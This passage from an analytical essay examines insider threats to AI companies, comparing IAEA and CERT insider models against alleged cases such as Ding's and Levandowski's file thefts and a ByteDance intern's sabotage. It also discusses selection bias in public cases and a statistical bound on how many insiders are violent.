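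They also suggest a reason an insider in Ding's position would carry on. The more time someone spends planning a theft and a new business, the harder it becomes to back out, especially if other people are depending on it. They say they could not confirm this from their cases and relied on psychological research into sunk costs. But it fits Ding, who by December 2023 had colleagues in China and investors to answer to. Leonid Smirnov, by contrast, had no partners or buyer, and said he would have stopped stealing uranium if a colleague had become suspicious.

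Li, Levandowski and Ding allegedly deleted traces, although Ding did so only after Google had suspended his access. Their cases are another, more ambiguous test. If the accounts are right, all three probably feared being identified, as the IAEA would expect, but they responded by trying to make identification less likely rather than by giving up the files.

The IAEA assumes only that insiders stop when identification is likely. That could still be true of someone who has just wiped the logs, since they may think identification has become unlikely. This reading is fair, but it makes the assumption much less useful to a company, which would need to know what the insider believes about its monitoring and can usually see only the insider's actions.

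Fraiture may be the only one of the eight who stopped voluntarily, but nobody knows whether he deleted the code out of fear or conscience, or because he no longer needed it.

These cases can show that insiders don't always stop, but not how often they do. Anyone who thought about copying files, worried about the logs and decided against it left no theft to discover. Moore and colleagues make the same point about their own sample of people who were not deterred. The known nuclear thefts are little help either, because the thieves never had to choose between stopping and going on in front of a guard. Bunn (2017), in *Scenarios of Insider Threats to Japan’s Nuclear Facilities and Materials*, writes that guards did not respond to any known theft of plutonium or highly enriched uranium until it was over.

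On the evidence so far, CERT's models predict the behaviour of these eight people better than the IAEA's categories do. The IAEA's scheme puts all eight in the same category, and its one specific prediction about people in that category fit Ding's case poorly. CERT's figures would suggest a new job, routine access, some copying close to the resignation and a discovery in which software played little part. But the comparison favours CERT, because it built its models from thefts of American companies' secrets that ended up in court, and most of the AI cases come from the same source. Its models are much less useful for understanding the LLaMA leak, where the leaker gave the weights to everyone and isn't known to have wanted a job or a business. The IAEA designed its categories partly for people who appear in neither CERT's cases nor the AI cases.

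### The cases that never become public

A theft can appear in a table like this one only if somebody notices it, the company decides it is worth reporting or suing over, and a court or a journalist makes it public. CERT's sample was similarly limited to crimes that were committed and prosecuted in the United States and documented well enough to study. Of the eleven people in the AI table, only the employee of Mistral's customer is known to have leaked a non-American company's model.

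These filters remove some kinds of cases more than others. Ding and Levandowski both attracted attention by promoting their new companies, and Moore and colleagues found the same thing in some of their cases. One thief demonstrated a slightly altered version of his old employer's software at a trade show, where his former colleagues saw it. People who steal to start a company eventually have to show it to someone, whereas a spy for a foreign intelligence service would not, and might stay in the job for years.

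Suppose, for illustration, that 20 aspiring founders and 20 spies steal from AI companies, and that the companies catch ten of the founders but only one of the spies. Anyone judging by the known cases would conclude that about 90% of the thieves are founders, when the true figure is half. Nobody knows the real detection rates, so nobody can correct the table for them.

Coerced insiders are missing too, though they are not rare in other fields. Bunn cites a 2014 Sandia National Laboratories study of major thefts from guarded places and transports outside the nuclear industry, in which coerced insiders were "by far the most common type". In a 2004 robbery in Northern Ireland, a gang needed two bank managers to open the vault, so it kidnapped both managers' families and forced the two to help it take £26 million. Guards also committed 41% of the insider thefts from guarded sites outside the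 nuclear industry in one database that Bunn mentions.

A thief can often steal from an AI company without being in the building, which is harder with a bank or vault, so the Sandia finding doesn't mean that most AI thefts involve coercion. But it does show that the profile of a typical insider depends heavily on which crimes are collected. Lists of trade secret cases consist mainly of ambitious people changing jobs, while lists of large robberies include many frightened people whose families are in danger. A coerced engineer at an AI company might also look like an ordinary thief in the logs, and would have good reason not to reveal the coercion.

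Quiet settlements keep another group of cases out of the table. A company that finds its files on a former employee's laptop can get them back, have the person sign an agreement and avoid telling customers and investors that its security failed. If Scale had accepted Mercor's offer to have the files destroyed, there would probably have been no lawsuit. Settled cases are probably milder on average than the ones in the table, so leaving them out would make insiders look more determined than they usually are. The absence of successful spies would bias the table in the other direction, and it is hard to say which effect is larger.

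### Sabotage and violence

A list of thefts also leaves out insiders who want to cause damage. In October 2024 ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, said it had dismissed an intern for maliciously interfering with the training of an AI model. It rejected reports that the sabotage had affected thousands of chips and cost it tens of millions of dollars. It later sued him for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million.

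If ByteDance is right, the intern was an active non-violent insider, because he had authorised access through his internship and interfered with the training himself, without force. The accusation comes from his employer, so it is no better proved than most of the lawsuits. But he is accused of damaging his employer's work rather than taking it, a type of case that is absent from the table.

Saboteurs also seem to have different motives from thieves. Bunn cites a study of computer sabotage in which 92% of cases followed a bad experience at work, such as a dismissal, demotion or dispute. Only 23% of the insiders in the theft cases CERT studied showed signs of dissatisfaction. A company that watches for people about to join a competitor could easily overlook an angry employee who has no plans to leave, and it might not identify him afterwards either. In 2014 somebody at the Doel-4 nuclear power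 plant in Belgium opened a locked valve and drained the turbine's lubricant, which shut the plant for months. Nobody knew who had done it when Bunn was writing more than two years later.

Other schemes separate these crimes from the start. INSA, an American trade association for intelligence and security firms, reviewed more than 35 types of insider threat for its short guide *Categories of Insider Threats*. It found no common vocabulary and settled on five groups: sabotage, theft of information, fraud, unintentional harm and workplace violence. The AI table covers essentially one of them. INSA's definition also includes anyone who once had authorised access, so it would cover the former xAI employee who tried to open an old document from OpenAI, while the IAEA's definition does not.

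None of the eight employees is known to have used or threatened force. Even on generous assumptions, eight cases are not enough to rule out violent insiders as a concern for AI companies.

Suppose that a share *p* of all insider adversaries at AI companies are violent, and that the eight are a random sample. The chance that one of them is non-violent is 1 − *p*, so the chance that all eight are is (1 − *p*)⁸. The largest value of *p* that one cannot reject at the usual 95% confidence level is the one that makes this chance 5%. For *n* cases with no violence, it is

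*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

With *n* = 8, the upper limit on the share of insiders who are violent is 31%. If the share were that high, a sample of eight would still contain no violent insiders about one time in twenty. Adding the three people from outside the developers' staff lowers the limit to 24%. Lowering it below 5% would take 59 cases without violence, and below 1% would take 299. None of the eight employees is known to have taken model weights, so the same formula gives an upper limit of 31% for that too.

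The true share of violent insiders is probably far below 31%, since most people who want a file have no reason to hurt anyone for it. That is a judgement about motives and opportunities, and the eight cases add very little to it. They are not a random sample, and they aren't independent, because three come from the dispute between Waymo and Uber and two from xAI's complaints about OpenAI. Most are also trade secret cases, where violence would seldom appear. If an employee threatened a guard to get into a data centre, the police would probably treat it as assault or robbery, and a search for trade secret thefts might miss it.
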